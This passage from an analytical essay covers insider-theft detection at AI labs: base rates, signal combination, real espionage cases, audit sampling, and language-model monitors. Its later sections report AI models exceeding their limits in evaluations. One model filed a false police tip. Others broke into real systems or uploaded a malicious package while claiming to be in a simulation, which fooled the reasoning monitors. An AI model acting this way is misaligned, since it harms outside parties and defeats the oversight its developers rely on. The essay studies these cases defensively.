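Many of the features that Yumlembam and colleagues used are poorly suited to an AI lab. They include work outside 9 a.m. to 5 p.m., visits to Wikileaks or Dropbox, files moved to removable devices, and the words "jobs" and "key-logging". Some of these could matter in a lab, but a check for after-hours activity would flag much of the training team. The CERT results are decent evidence that software can pick out planted oddities in office logs, but very weak evidence that it could distinguish Alice from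 a thief.

### One theft in 100,000 sessions

Even a detector that worked well in an AI lab would flag far more legitimate sessions than thefts if thefts were rare. A lab with 200 researchers who each open weights in two sessions a day, 250 days a year, would have 100,000 sessions a year. If one of them were a theft, a detector that catches 90 percent of thefts and has a false-positive rate of 1 percent would probably flag it, along with about 1,000 legitimate sessions.

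When an alarm goes off, the lab needs to know the chance that the session was a theft. This is different from the chance that a theft sets off the alarm, which is about 90 percent, though many people would give that figure for both. Bayes' rule relates the two.

The chance that a session is a theft *and* raises an alarm is P(theft) × P(alarm | theft), where the bar means "given". The chance that it is innocent and raises an alarm is P(innocent) × P(alarm | innocent). Every alarm belongs to one of these two groups, so the share of alarms that are real is the first divided by the sum of both:

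```
                              P(theft) × P(alarm | theft)
P(theft | alarm) = ─────────────────────────────────────────────────────────────────
                   P(theft) × P(alarm | theft) + P(innocent) × P(alarm | innocent)

                 = (0.00001 × 0.9) ÷ (0.00001 × 0.9 + 0.99999 × 0.01)

                 ≈ 0.0009
```

So about one alarm in 1,100 is real. One percent of the 99,999 innocent sessions trigger false alarms, which is about 1,000 a year, or four every working day, and the one theft probably triggers an alarm too.

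The average researcher would trigger five false alarms a year. If the alarms fell at random, all but one or two of the 200 researchers would trigger at least one. The lab also doesn't know how often thefts actually happen. If there were only one in ten years, about one alarm in 11,000 would be real.

The base-rate fallacy is ignoring how rare an event is when judging an alarm. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) applied the idea to computer security, using an imaginary site that produced a million audit records a day, 20 of them from intrusions. If a detector caught every intrusion and flagged one innocent record in 100,000, a third of its alarms would still be false. If it caught 70 percent of intrusions, the share of real alarms would fall only from 66 to 58 percent.

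Axelsson concluded that the false-positive rate limits a detector much more than the share of attacks it catches. In the example lab, raising the detection rate from 90 to 100 percent would raise the chance that an alarm is real from one in 1,100 to one in 1,000. Cutting the false-positive rate from 1 to 0.1 percent would raise it to about one in 110. For half the alarms to be real, the detector could flag only about one innocent session in 110,000.

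Axelsson found no experiments on how security staff respond to false alarms, but studies of power stations, paper mills and ships suggested that most operators would stop trusting a device well before half its alarms were false.

### What combining signals would change

A lab can sharply cut false alarms by requiring at least two signals before it raises an alarm. Suppose it has three detectors, one for the volume of data leaving, one for the destination and one for the link to assigned work. Each catches 90 percent of thefts and flags 1 percent of innocent sessions. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so a false alarm or missed theft by one detector doesn't make the same error by another more likely.

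| When the lab raises an alarm | Chance of catching the theft | False alarms a year | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One signal | 90% | 1,000 | 1 in 1,100 |
| Either of two signals | 99% | 1,990 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Both of two signals | 81% | 10 | 1 in 13 |
| All three signals | 73% | 0.1 | 7 in 8 |

The improvement is so large because each signal multiplies the odds of theft. A theft is 90 times as likely as an innocent session to trigger a given detector. Those odds start at 1 to 99,999. One signal raises them to about 1 to 1,100, a second to about 1 to 12, and a third to about 7 to 1.

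The second row shows that if a lab buys another detector and lets it raise alarms on its own, the reviewers get twice as many false alarms.

Real signals are seldom independent. When a team moves its work to a new data centre, it sends a lot of data to an unfamiliar address, which triggers both the volume detector and the destination detector. If a fifth of the innocent sessions that trigger the first detector also triggered the second, the lab would have 200 false alarms a year instead of 10, and only about one alarm in 250 would be real. The lab should therefore combine signals that have different innocent causes. Whether a researcher had a reason to open run 7 has little to do with how much data left the building, so combining those two signals works better than combining volume and destination.

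Kausar and colleagues tested a version of this idea on release 4.2. A system of simple rules and thresholds caught every insider but produced 79.7 false positives a day. Requiring several kinds of evidence reduced false positives to 6.3 a day but lowered the share of insiders caught to 81 percent. The roughly 13-fold reduction in false positives is useful but far smaller than the 100-fold reduction in the table above. Overlap between the signals is a likely reason.

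About 58 percent of the people their stricter system flagged were malicious, which sounds much better than one in 13. But the test covered only 252 users, and the scores suggest that these included all 70 of the release's insiders. If so, flagging everybody would have been right 28 percent of the time. (The paper also calls CERT a real company dataset, which it isn't.)

Evidence can also build up over time. Beadles and Cain scored six-day periods by their two most suspicious days and reached 0.84 on their stricter measure, where a random ranking would get about 0.13. This would help a lab most against someone who takes data out in small portions.

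An alarm that requires more than one signal will miss incidents that leave only one trace. Flynt tested AI models as detectors on a simulated company and found that a two-signal rule could never flag a careless employee who had put a password into shared code. An AI lab could have a similar accident if a researcher saved a checkpoint to a public folder. A very strong signal, such as hundreds of gigabytes going to an unapproved destination, should therefore raise an alarm by itself.

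Detectors already in use give some reason for optimism. *GenAI-Driven Threat Detection with Microsoft Security Copilot* (2026) reports that customers judged 80 percent of 1,088 alerts from Microsoft's AI detector to be correct. The detector did best on activity after a break-in, where several pieces of evidence usually support each other, and worst on the break-in itself. But it looks for intrusions in general, not for insiders, and it examines incidents already under investigation. Attacks are probably far more common in those incidents than in a researcher's ordinary sessions, which makes a high share of correct alerts easier to achieve.

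The closest real example is Facade, which Google has used to detect insider threats since 2018 (Kantchelian, Neo and colleagues, 2024). It scores each access by its context. One neural network summarises what a person does, based on their role and the colleagues they meet, review code with or share a manager with. Another summarises a file or database by who has recently opened it. An access gets a high score if the two summaries are far apart. Facade also ignores an odd access when several similar colleagues did the same thing at about the same time, since they probably had a shared reason.

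To test the detector, 15 Google employees spent two weeks looking for sensitive information, including AI research and model weights, outside their normal work. Kantchelian and colleagues simulated reviewing the ten most suspicious people each day and found three or four of the 15. Google has over 100,000 employees, so these reviews would falsely flag less than 0.01 percent of them a day. At that rate, the example lab would have about five false alarms a year, and the detector would catch roughly one theft in four.

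Kantchelian and colleagues accept missed attacks to keep the number of alarms usable, so they may not consider three or four out of 15 a poor result. They also consider CERT a bad guide to how many false alarms a detector would raise in a large company. They argue that its innocent activity is so predictable that detectors tested on it may seem to raise fewer.

Facade can't detect misuse that looks like a person's everyday work, such as a rogue employee opening sensitive files from their own project, and Google relies on other defences for that. This gap matters a great deal for model weights. If Alice decided to steal a checkpoint from run 7, Facade wouldn't flag her for opening it, so the lab would have to detect the weights leaving.

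## What logs contributed to real insider cases

Logs can help a security team with detection and reconstruction. In detection, a log entry gives the organisation its first reason to suspect someone. In reconstruction, the organisation already has a reason, such as a tip or a resignation, and uses the logs to find out what happened. Reconstruction is much easier because an investigator with a name and a rough date can ignore nearly all of the log.

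The five cases below all involve staff whose employer had given them an account. None centres on a checkpoint opened in a notebook, so they are only indirect evidence about notebook recording, but they do show when people looked at the records they had.

### Linwei Ding at Google

Ding was a software engineer who worked on Google's AI data centres. According to the federal indictment, he began uploading confidential files to a personal cloud account on 21 May 2022 and continued for almost a year. Prosecutors eventually counted more than 1,000 files, which described Google's AI chips and the software that coordinates thousands of them. During the same period, Ding took a senior role at one Chinese AI company and founded another.

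According to the indictment, Google at the time monitored and logged certain transfers in and out of its network and kept records of logins and badge use. But Ding changed the form of the material before uploading it, which prosecutors say helped him avoid immediate detection.

Google caught a later upload much faster. On 2 December 2023, Ding uploaded more files to a second personal account while in China, and by 8 December a Google investigator had questioned him about it. Ding said he wanted the files as evidence of his work and had no plans to leave Google. He signed a statement that he had deleted them, but he didn't mention the earlier uploads.

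He resigned on 26 December. Three days later, Google learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of his own company. It cut off his access and searched the history of his network activity only after learning this, and found the uploads from 2022 and 2023, the first of them made about 19 months earlier.

In this case, the logs probably prompted the first interview, although the matter nearly ended there. They also let Google reconstruct the larger theft after it heard about the speech, because it still had the old records. If Google had kept logs for only 30 days, as in JetBrains' sample configuration, it would have found the December upload at most.

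Google's badge records indicated that Ding was at his office in the United States on days when he was in China. Security video showed that another employee had scanned his badge for him. The badge system had recorded the scans correctly, but an investigator who relied on it alone would have wrongly concluded that Ding was in the office.

In January 2026, a jury in San Francisco convicted Ding on all 14 counts, seven of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. The logs also mattered because information counts as a trade secret under US law only if its owner took reasonable measures to keep it secret, and the indictment lists Google's monitoring among those measures. A log can therefore help a company in court even if nobody read it at the time.

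### A routine log review at xAI

In a lawsuit filed in August 2025, xAI alleged that Xuechen Li, an engineer who worked on its Grok models, copied confidential files from his work laptop to a personal system on 25 July, after accepting a job at OpenAI. He resigned three days later. xAI says it discovered the copying on 11 August, during a routine review of logs from software meant to detect and prevent exfiltration.

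If that is right, the log raised the first suspicion, 17 days after the copying and two weeks after Li had left. That was quick compared with the other cases, but too late to stop the files from leaving. xAI calls the review routine and doesn't attribute it to Li's resignation, though many companies look more closely at people who have just resigned.

xAI also alleges that Li admitted taking files and deleting browser history and system logs from his machine. The security software's records evidently survived. In September 2025, a judge temporarily restricted Li's work on generative AI for competitors. That order was a precaution and not a finding that he had stolen anything.

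The logs were less useful for showing where the files went next. A federal judge dismissed xAI's separate suit against OpenAI without leave to amend, according to Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI*. The judge found that xAI's complaint, even after one revision, gave too little reason to think that OpenAI had knowingly acquired or used secrets that departing xAI staff brought with them. An employer's logs can track a file only within the employer's own systems, so tracing it further takes a search warrant, a court order or a witness.

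### The hidden recorder at OpenAI

In the newest case, OpenAI staff found a recording device plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room on 30 September 2026. On 9 October, federal agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer who had joined the company in July 2025. Prosecutors charged him with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept conversations, an offence that carries up to five years in prison. He hasn't stood trial, and the claims about his conduct below are allegations.

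The Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) credits OpenAI personnel with discovering the device and mentions no alert or log entry that led them to it. By then, however, several systems had collected records that look damning in hindsight. The table lists these records in order, drawing on Gioino's account of the FBI affidavit in *FBI says an OpenAI engineer used his wife's AI chatbot* (2026) and on Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Charged Over Alleged Hidden Recording Device* (2026), which summarises prosecutors' statements and press reports.

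| Date in 2026 | Record | What it allegedly contains |
|---|---|---|
| 17 August to 16 September | Queries to OpenAI's internal AI tool | Questions about meeting rooms, their capacity and calendars, and where executives and outside partners meet |
| September | Office security video | Alfozan near the conference room on 10 days, although he had no authority to use it |
| 24 to 30 September | Prompts from a chatbot account linked to his wife | Questions about building, installing and remotely accessing a recorder |
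| 28 September | Office security video | Alfozan near the room from 2:18 p.m. to 6:30 p.m., on the day that OpenAI believes the device went in |
| 5 October | A camera installed in the room after the discovery | Alfozan looking behind the television |

The activity in the first row began more than six weeks before anyone found the device. AsiaOne, citing a court filing, reports that Alfozan also used the internal tool to search for documents about executives visiting Saudi Arabia, his home country, and to find out which officials were likely to attend meetings with Saudi ministers. Gioino's outlet, Fortune, asked OpenAI whether any of Alfozan's prompts had alerted the company before the device was found, but had received no answer when it published.

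It would be unfair to fault OpenAI for not catching him from the queries. A fairly new employee has good reason to ask which rooms seat six people or what is on a room's calendar today. The questions about Saudi ministers are stranger, but at a company that deals with governments, plenty of people presumably ask about such visits. The queries look suspicious mostly when combined with the video, and nobody had a reason to combine them until someone found a device.

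The records then became useful very quickly. In a statement quoted in *OpenAI fires Saudi employee accused of planting a bug* (Wheatley, 2026), OpenAI said it used its own models to understand the device and identify the employee who had planted it. The statement does not specify which records the models examined. Investigators had a suspect by 5 October, when security staff searched a bag that Alfozan had left in a printer room. According to the affidavit, the bag contained his wallet, his ID and a second recording board.

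The chatbot prompts raise the problem of tying an account to a person, because the account belonged to Alfozan's wife, whom prosecutors have not charged. Prosecutors link the account to him through identifiers it shared with his own account and its use of the same internet addresses. A jury may find this evidence persuasive, but it requires inferring who typed the prompts.

The device was poor evidence of what anyone had overheard, because OpenAI copied its memory card but none of the files could be recovered or decrypted. According to CNBC reporting relayed in Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026), prosecutors later said that Alfozan's personal computer held hundreds of audio files, dozens of which captured people talking at OpenAI on dates throughout September. If so, the recording began well before 28 September, and OpenAI's systems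 missed it for weeks. The strongest evidence of what left the building would then come from a search of the suspect's own computer, which no company log could replace.

Prosecutors also say he uploaded files to Dropbox and photographed confidential ones (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*). Network monitoring might catch an upload but cannot catch a photograph of a screen, although an access log might still show which file was open.

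The defence's motion for his release stated that prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets or acting as an unregistered agent of Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors replied that their investigation wasn't finished. *OpenAI employee arrested for listening device communicated with Saudi royal, feds say* (ABC News, 2026) describes messages in which a member of the Saudi royal family tried to recruit him for an AI project. Prosecutors have emphasized these messages and his one-way ticket to Saudi Arabia. His lawyers say he bought his family's tickets more than two weeks before the alleged installation, for about two months of paternity leave, according to *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room planned to fly* (Ortutay and Marcelo, 2026).

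A magistrate judge allowed the defendant's release on a $1 million bond in late November. On 3 December, prosecutors were due to ask a judge to send him back to custody, according to KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy*. Jury selection is scheduled for 20 January.

OpenAI has also used its records to limit the apparent damage. It said in October that it had "no indications" that Alfozan had inappropriately accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. Showing what an insider did not take is a third use for logs, and probably an underrated one. Finding no record of access means a lot if the logs capture every opening of a checkpoint, but OpenAI hasn't published what its logs cover.

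### Joshua Schulte and the missing records at the CIA

On 7 March 2017, WikiLeaks began publishing a large collection of the CIA's hacking tools under the name Vault 7. The CIA learned of the theft from the publication. According to the evidence at trial, Schulte, a CIA programmer who wrote such tools, had taken the files on 20 April 2016, ten and a half months earlier.

Schulte worked on a separate network for software developers. An internal CIA task force reported in October 2017 that this network "lacked user activity monitoring and a robust server audit capability". Users also shared administrator passwords, and the network had no effective controls on removable media. The agency's main office network had safeguards that the developers' network was not required to have.

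As a result, the task force couldn't determine what data had been lost. Its estimate ranged from 180 gigabytes to 34 terabytes. An AI lab with a range that wide wouldn't know whether it had lost a folder of code or several frontier checkpoints.

Investigators still built a case from the records that remained. They matched the published material to an agency backup from 3 March 2016. The backup's file data showed that someone had opened it on 20 April, long after anyone would normally have needed it. Traces on Schulte's workstation connected him to the system at the time, even though he had deleted log files that evening. Prosecutors presented the deletions as evidence against him.

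Schulte's defence argued that the network was so badly secured that many other people could have taken the files, and in March 2020 the first jury couldn't agree on the main charges. A second jury convicted him in July 2022, and in February 2024 a judge sentenced him to 40 years in prison, partly for other crimes. Shared passwords made it hard to prove who had used an administrator's account, and better records might have settled that sooner.

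### Wen Ho Lee and logs that waited for years

Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, logged a scientist's transfers of weapons files, but investigators took years to look at the logs. The laboratory kept classified and unclassified work on separate parts of its computer network and recorded file transfers between them. In 1993 and 1994, the scientist, Lee, moved files used to simulate nuclear weapons to the unclassified part and copied them to portable tapes. He made another tape in 1997.

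The FBI began investigating Lee in 1996 over a separate matter, the suspected leak of a warhead design to China. It did not search his office computer until March 1999, largely because officials believed they needed a warrant and lacked the evidence to get one. But Lee had signed a form in 1995 accepting that the laboratory monitored and recorded his use of its systems. Later government reviews criticised the FBI and the Energy Department for failing to find out that he had signed it.

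Once investigators looked, they could reconstruct transfers more than five years old. They could show which files had moved and when, but not why, or what had become of the tapes. Lee said the tapes were backups and that he had thrown the missing ones away. Prosecutors never charged him with passing secrets to anyone. In September 2000 he pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling national defence information, and prosecutors dropped the other 58. The judge apologised to him for the harsh conditions in which the government had held him for nine months.

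Lee's case also shows a risk of reconstructing past activity from logs. The laboratory's former head of counterintelligence said investigators had focused on Lee because of his ethnicity. If investigators settle on a suspect first and then search enough years of detailed logs, they may well find a violation unrelated to their original suspicion.

### How often the logs came first

| Case | Time from first known act to suspicion | What raised suspicion | What the records then contributed |
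|---|---|---|---|
| Ding | 19 months for the main uploads, six days for the last | A late upload, then news of a speech in Beijing | A history of the earlier uploads |
| Li (alleged) | 17 days | A routine review of exfiltration logs | The copying from his work laptop |
| Alfozan (alleged) | More than six weeks | Staff found a device | His questions about rooms, and his movements |
| Schulte | Ten and a half months | WikiLeaks published the files | The date and source of the theft, but not its size |
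| Lee | About three years from the first transfers, and six until anyone found them | An unrelated espionage inquiry | Which files had moved, and when |

Logs clearly prompted the investigation only in Li's case, and that rests on xAI's own account. In Ding's case, logs led to the discovery of a small upload, but the large ones went undetected for over a year and a half. The other three investigations began with something outside the logs. Five well-known cases are far too few for a percentage, but they fit the view that logs are more useful for reconstructing what an insider did than for detecting it.

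Both of the early detections came from records of data leaving for a personal account or device, which is consistent with the earlier argument that egress is the best single signal. Neither came from anyone reading a researcher's code or replaying a session. Ding's case also shows the importance of investigating thoroughly after an alert. Google identified him within a week and already had records of his earlier uploads, but it seems to have accepted his explanation. Searching those records on 8 December would probably have uncovered everything three weeks sooner.

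Full session recording would have helped most at the CIA. If Schulte had been unable to delete the recording, a replay could have narrowed the estimate of how much data he took, which ranged from 180 gigabytes to 34 terabytes. Recording would have added less at Google, where transfer logs already identified the files, and it would have revealed little in the case that involved a microphone behind a television.

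Reconstructing what an insider did also requires keeping records for longer than it takes someone to become suspicious. That means at least one year in Schulte's case and six in Lee's. Logs of logins and file access are small enough for a lab to keep that long fairly easily. Screen recordings are larger and reveal far more if they leak, so the case for keeping them for years is weaker.

### The cases nobody hears about

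All of this evidence comes from cases that became public, so it leaves out thefts that nobody noticed. The Vault 7 theft is in the table only because the recipient wanted publicity. The CIA's task force wrote that if a hostile state had taken the tools and kept quiet, "we might still be unaware of the loss". A competitor or foreign government running a stolen model would not want publicity either.

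Companies also settle many cases privately. An employer that catches someone uploading files may take back the laptop, get a signed promise and let the person go, because a lawsuit would publicize its weak security and might expose the secrets it wants to protect. Google's first response to Ding was similar. If he had not attended the investor event in Beijing, he might have left in January 2024 with only a signed statement in his file and no press coverage.

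These gaps bias the sample in different directions. Quiet settlements probably hide many cases in which a log raised a prompt alarm, because small thefts caught early are the easiest to settle. This would make logs look worse at detection than they are. Undetected thefts have the opposite effect, because in each one the logs either raised no alarm or raised one that nobody followed up. Prosecutors also prefer cases with strong evidence, so public cases make logs look better at reconstruction than they usually are. Nobody knows how large any of these effects is. The claim that logs mostly help reconstruct thefts after the fact is therefore fairly safe for famous cases but much less certain for insiders in general.

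### What colleagues had noticed

People can also provide early warning. RAND cites a US Defense Department finding that people had noticed concerning behaviour in almost 40 percent of convicted exfiltration cases. Schulte's behaviour had also drawn attention before the theft. He had fallen out bitterly with a colleague and his managers, and the CIA had removed some of his administrator rights.

The finding suggests that labs should make it easy to report a worry, but it doesn't show that such reports would catch many thieves. It covers only people who were convicted, and some of them may have been caught because a colleague noticed something. After an arrest, people also tend to see new meaning in an old argument or an odd remark. More than 60 percent of the cases had no such concern on record.

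It also leaves out how many honest employees behave in ways that worry their colleagues. Suppose 40 percent of thieves and 4 percent of honest staff do, and one person in a company of 1,000 is a thief. About 40 honest people would worry a colleague, so a given report would have only about a 1 percent chance of pointing to the thief. Some of the 40 would just be going through a divorce or arguing with their manager about safety.

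A colleague's report of unease about a researcher is far too weak to justify an accusation, but it can justify a brief look at whether the researcher's recent transfers match their work. Logs are good for reconstructing what one person did, and with a search this narrow the lab doesn't have to read everyone's records. The lab would need rules on who may request such a search and on what grounds, since the unease can come from prejudice as easily as from observation.

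## Who reviews the recordings, and how much they can cover

If a lab wants to use its recordings to find suspicious activity it doesn't already know about, someone has to review them without a suspect in mind. But a lab makes far more recordings than it could pay people to watch.

### The cost of watching everything

In the example lab, 200 researchers open weights in 100,000 sessions a year. If each session lasts two hours, the lab records 200,000 hours a year. A full-time reviewer might watch 1,500 hours a year, after holidays, meetings and writing reports, so full review would take about 133 people. That is more than the whole security team of about 100 that RAND recommends at SL4, and that team also has other work.

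Most labs would have to review a sample. A random 1 percent comes to 2,000 hours, or 1.3 reviewers. If the year's only theft happens in one session, this sample has a 1 percent chance of including it. A theft that takes several sessions is easier to catch. If reviewers watch a share *f* of all sessions and the theft takes *k* of them, the chance that they watch at least one is:

```
1 − (1 − f)^k
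```

| Share reviewed | Reviewers needed | Chance of watching a one-session theft | Chance of watching part of a ten-session theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.3 | 1% | 10% |
| 5% | 6.7 | 5% | 40% |
| 20% | 27 | 20% | 89% |
| 100% | 133 | 100% | 100% |

The reviewer still has to recognise the theft, so the real chances of catching it are lower.

Finding no thefts in a random sample of sessions is weak evidence that none occurred. If reviewers watch 1,000 random sessions and find no thefts, the lab can be 95 percent confident only that thefts make up less than about 0.3 percent of sessions. In 100,000 sessions, that could still be almost 300 thefts. Random review is better at measuring common problems, such as researchers forgetting to delete working copies of a checkpoint.

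All these figures are based on reviewers watching at normal speed. If a reviewer could judge a session in six minutes from its code and transfer records, the lab could cover every session with fewer than seven people. This is a strong reason to record searchable text instead of video, although someone reading that fast will miss things.

### A false police tip that went unread for 72 days

An unread record can help a later investigation, but it doesn't protect anyone in the meantime. Anthropic learned this from an incident on 18 July 2026, during a test in which its model Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the model filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, claiming that it might have information about an unsolved murder.

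The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near the street named on the page, but the page contained no description of the killer, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy things or submit anything destructive, but hadn't prohibited submitting forms.

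Anthropic's logs contained the whole episode, but the company didn't find it there until 28 September, 72 days later, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). Anthropic told the police on 7 October, and they then found the tip in their own records, marked as spam. The tip did little harm because a spam filter caught it and nobody forwarded it to detectives, not because of Anthropic's logging. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

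Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes this and similar cases as having had minimal real-world impact. Anthropic nevertheless turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. A lab with too few reviewers could similarly reduce the number of notebook sessions in which researchers have full access to weights.

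### Picking the riskiest sessions

The usual alternative to a random sample is risk-based sampling. Software scores each session for signs of theft, and reviewers start with the highest score and work down until they run out of time.

Google's detector, Facade, found about a quarter of the test snoopers, which gives a rough idea of how much risk scores could help. If the example lab's scores put a quarter of thefts among the riskiest 1 percent of sessions, the same 1.3 reviewers would have a 25 percent chance of watching the year's one theft, instead of 1 percent without the scores.

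The lab should still choose some sessions at random. A score reflects what its designers expect a theft to look like, and a random sample can reveal what they overlooked. Suppose reviewers watch the 900 riskiest sessions and 100 random ones from the rest. The random sessions have only about a 0.1 percent chance of including a particular theft, so they're nearly useless for catching thieves. But if several of them involve careless handling of weights despite their low scores, the lab needs to improve the scoring.

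### Setting aside accesses that have a reason

Hospitals have a similar problem. They let staff open far more patient records than their work requires, because a locked record can endanger a patient, and they check access logs afterwards to catch snooping. Fabbri and LeFevre (2011), in *Explanation-Based Auditing*, proposed identifying the legitimate accesses first. If software can find a reason for most accesses, reviewers can concentrate on the rest.

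An explanation in their system is a path through the hospital's database from the patient to the employee. If Dr Dave opens a patient's record and the appointments table shows she had an appointment with him, the appointment explains the access. The general pattern, "the patient had an appointment with this employee", is called an explanation template, and one database query can check it against the whole log. A longer template might connect the patient to a doctor and the doctor to a nurse on the same team.

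The software can also find templates by itself. It starts with short paths, discards any that explain less than 1 percent of the accesses it is studying, and extends the others. An administrator then checks that the remaining templates make sense. The software found 277 templates in six days of data, few enough for a person to read.

Fabbri and LeFevre tested the method on a week of records from the University of Michigan's health system, with about 4.5 million accesses by 12,000 users. A few simple templates explained 90 percent of the accesses, but most of those were repeats, in which someone opened a record they had opened before. Among first accesses, templates based on appointments, visits and documents explained only 11 percent.

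Much of the problem was that appointments list the doctor but not the nurses. Fabbri and LeFevre had the software infer working groups by finding employees who opened the same patients' records. One group combined psychiatric staff with medical students who were training there that week, a link that the students' department code would not have shown. With these groups, the system explained over 94 percent of all accesses. After they added laboratory, medication and radiology orders, and the templates that the software had found, the share of first accesses it could explain rose to 73 percent on the test day.

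Even 6 percent of 4.5 million is 270,000 accesses a week, too many to investigate by hand. An AI lab has fewer sessions and could do better. Its templates might connect a checkpoint to a training run, the run to a fault report, and the report to the researcher assigned to it. If these templates explained 94 percent of the example lab's sessions, eight reviewers could watch the remaining 6,000 in full. The result would depend heavily on whether researchers kept their task lists up to date.

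The method can also classify improper accesses as legitimate. To measure this, Fabbri and LeFevre mixed the real log with an equal number of fake accesses, each pairing a random employee with a random patient. With the working groups and the original data, over 90 percent of the accesses that the templates explained were real. Adding the extra medical orders lowered this to 66 percent. Real snoopers would probably be harder to distinguish from legitimate users, since they tend to look up colleagues, relatives and celebrities, and sometimes work on the ward where that person is a patient.

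Repeat access is a particularly risky template, because someone who snoops once can use that first access to explain looking again. A lab should accept a repeat only if it could explain the original access. It also shouldn't treat an explanation for opening a checkpoint as an explanation for what happens next. Alice's assignment to run 7 justifies loading its weights, but it doesn't explain a 250 GB transfer to an outside server.

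A later method needs no recorded reason. *Adoption and Effectiveness of AI-Based Anomaly Detection* (2026) describes how Menon and colleagues in 2014 used the habits of similar employees to predict which records an employee would open, much as a shop recommends products. They used past data from a single hospital and left out context such as the time of day. A lab with a few hundred researchers, many doing work that nobody else does, would have less data for finding similar people.

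### Inspecting someone who adapts

An insider may learn how the lab chooses sessions, which is a weakness of both scores and explanations. Audit games are mathematical models of this problem. The game in *Audit Games* (2013) is between a defender, such as a hospital, and an adversary, such as an employee. The defender commits to a chance of inspecting each target and a level of punishment. The adversary learns this plan and chooses their best response. Economists call this a Stackelberg game. The defender can make the plan public because it contains only probabilities, so the adversary still doesn't know whether a particular session will be inspected.

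Suppose researchers open a frontier checkpoint in 100 sessions a week and an older one in another 100, and reviewers can watch 60 sessions in all. A thief would gain 10 points from stealing the frontier model or 5 from the older one, and would lose 10 if a reviewer watched the session. If reviewers watch 30 sessions of each, stealing the frontier model gives an expected gain of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4 points. Other ways of dividing the reviews give different results:

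| Frontier sessions watched | Older sessions watched | Expected gain from frontier model | Expected gain from older model | Thief's best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30 | 4 | 0.5 | 4 |
| 60 | 0 | −2 | 5 | 5 |
| 40 | 20 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Assigning every reviewer to the frontier model, the more valuable of the two, gives the worst result because the thief will take the other one. Under the best plan, reviewers watch the frontier model more often, but only enough to make the two models equally attractive to the thief.

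The lab could also raise the punishment. If a thief lost 20 points when caught, watching 36 frontier sessions and 24 older ones would be enough to make the thief expect to lose from either theft, with no extra reviewers. The model counts harsh punishments against the defender, because otherwise the harshest one available would always be the best choice.

*Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2014) extends the model to several auditors who can each check only certain kinds of violation. This is more realistic for a lab, where an interpretability expert may be a poor judge of a session spent on a chip fault. The paper's algorithm finds a plan as close to the best as the user wants, in reasonable computing time.

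*Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) covers many different people at once, each submitting a report that may be false. The auditor decides how often to check each kind of report. For a lab, the report could be a researcher's reason for requesting access to weights. If "debugging" were checked far less often than "copying to a new data centre", dishonest researchers would have an incentive to write "debugging".

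These models are useful for spotting bad plans, like the one in the second row of the table, but their exact numbers depend on guesses. A lab doesn't know what a checkpoint is worth to a thief, and someone blackmailed by a foreign government may not weigh the odds. The toy example also assumes that a reviewer who watches a theft always recognises it. If reviewers missed half the thefts they watched, the 40–20 plan would leave the thief an expected gain of 6 points from the frontier model instead of 2.

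### Letting a language model read first

A language model could give reviewers a short summary of every session. Software would first combine the session's code, outputs, file accesses and network transfers into one timeline and split it into pieces short enough for the model. The model would summarise each piece, merge the summaries and note the time of anything odd, so that a reviewer could go straight to that part of the recording. The summary could leave out the one event that matters or make routine work sound sinister.

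The closest measurements come from models that check the transcripts of AI agents, which resemble recorded notebook sessions. In *SHADE-Arena* (2025), Kutasov and colleagues gave agents an ordinary task and a harmful one to carry out secretly, and had other models judge the transcripts. The best monitor reached a ROC-AUC of 0.87 out of 1, which would be far too weak to find one theft in 100,000 sessions, but the best models have improved a great deal since then.

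Anthropic has since used this kind of review on a large scale. In July 2026, it searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests and found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems. The search missed a set of transcripts, and in August Anthropic found a fourth incident among them, from January. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A simple filter picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The review found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

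Claude reviewed 9.2 million transcripts. At one minute each, this would have taken about 100 human reviewers a year, so the review was feasible only because it was automated. The four serious incidents involved seven test runs, so they accounted for fewer than one in a million of the transcripts.

The January incident went unnoticed because the search didn't include the relevant transcripts, so a better summary wouldn't have helped. A lab should therefore compare its list of approved sessions with its list of reviewed recordings and find out why any sessions weren't reviewed.

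Anthropic also tested whether its new monitors would have caught the incidents. One group of these monitors, which reads the model's written reasoning after the fact, would have missed the case Anthropic found most worrying, in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. The model repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation, which led the monitors to judge that no real harm was being done.

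Notebooks have the same problem, because they are full of comments and notes by the person under review. If a cell begins with the comment "clean up temporary files", a summary may repeat that as fact. The lab can reduce this risk by having one model summarise only the file and network records, which the researcher didn't write, and checking whether that summary agrees with the summary of the notebook.

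### How reviewers' attention declines

People find it hard to watch for rare events. The psychologist Norman Mackworth showed this in the 1940s, in research prompted by radar operators who missed submarines. Volunteers watched a pointer move around a dial for two hours and were asked to press a key whenever it made an occasional double jump. They missed about 16 percent of the double jumps in the first half-hour and about 26 percent in the second.

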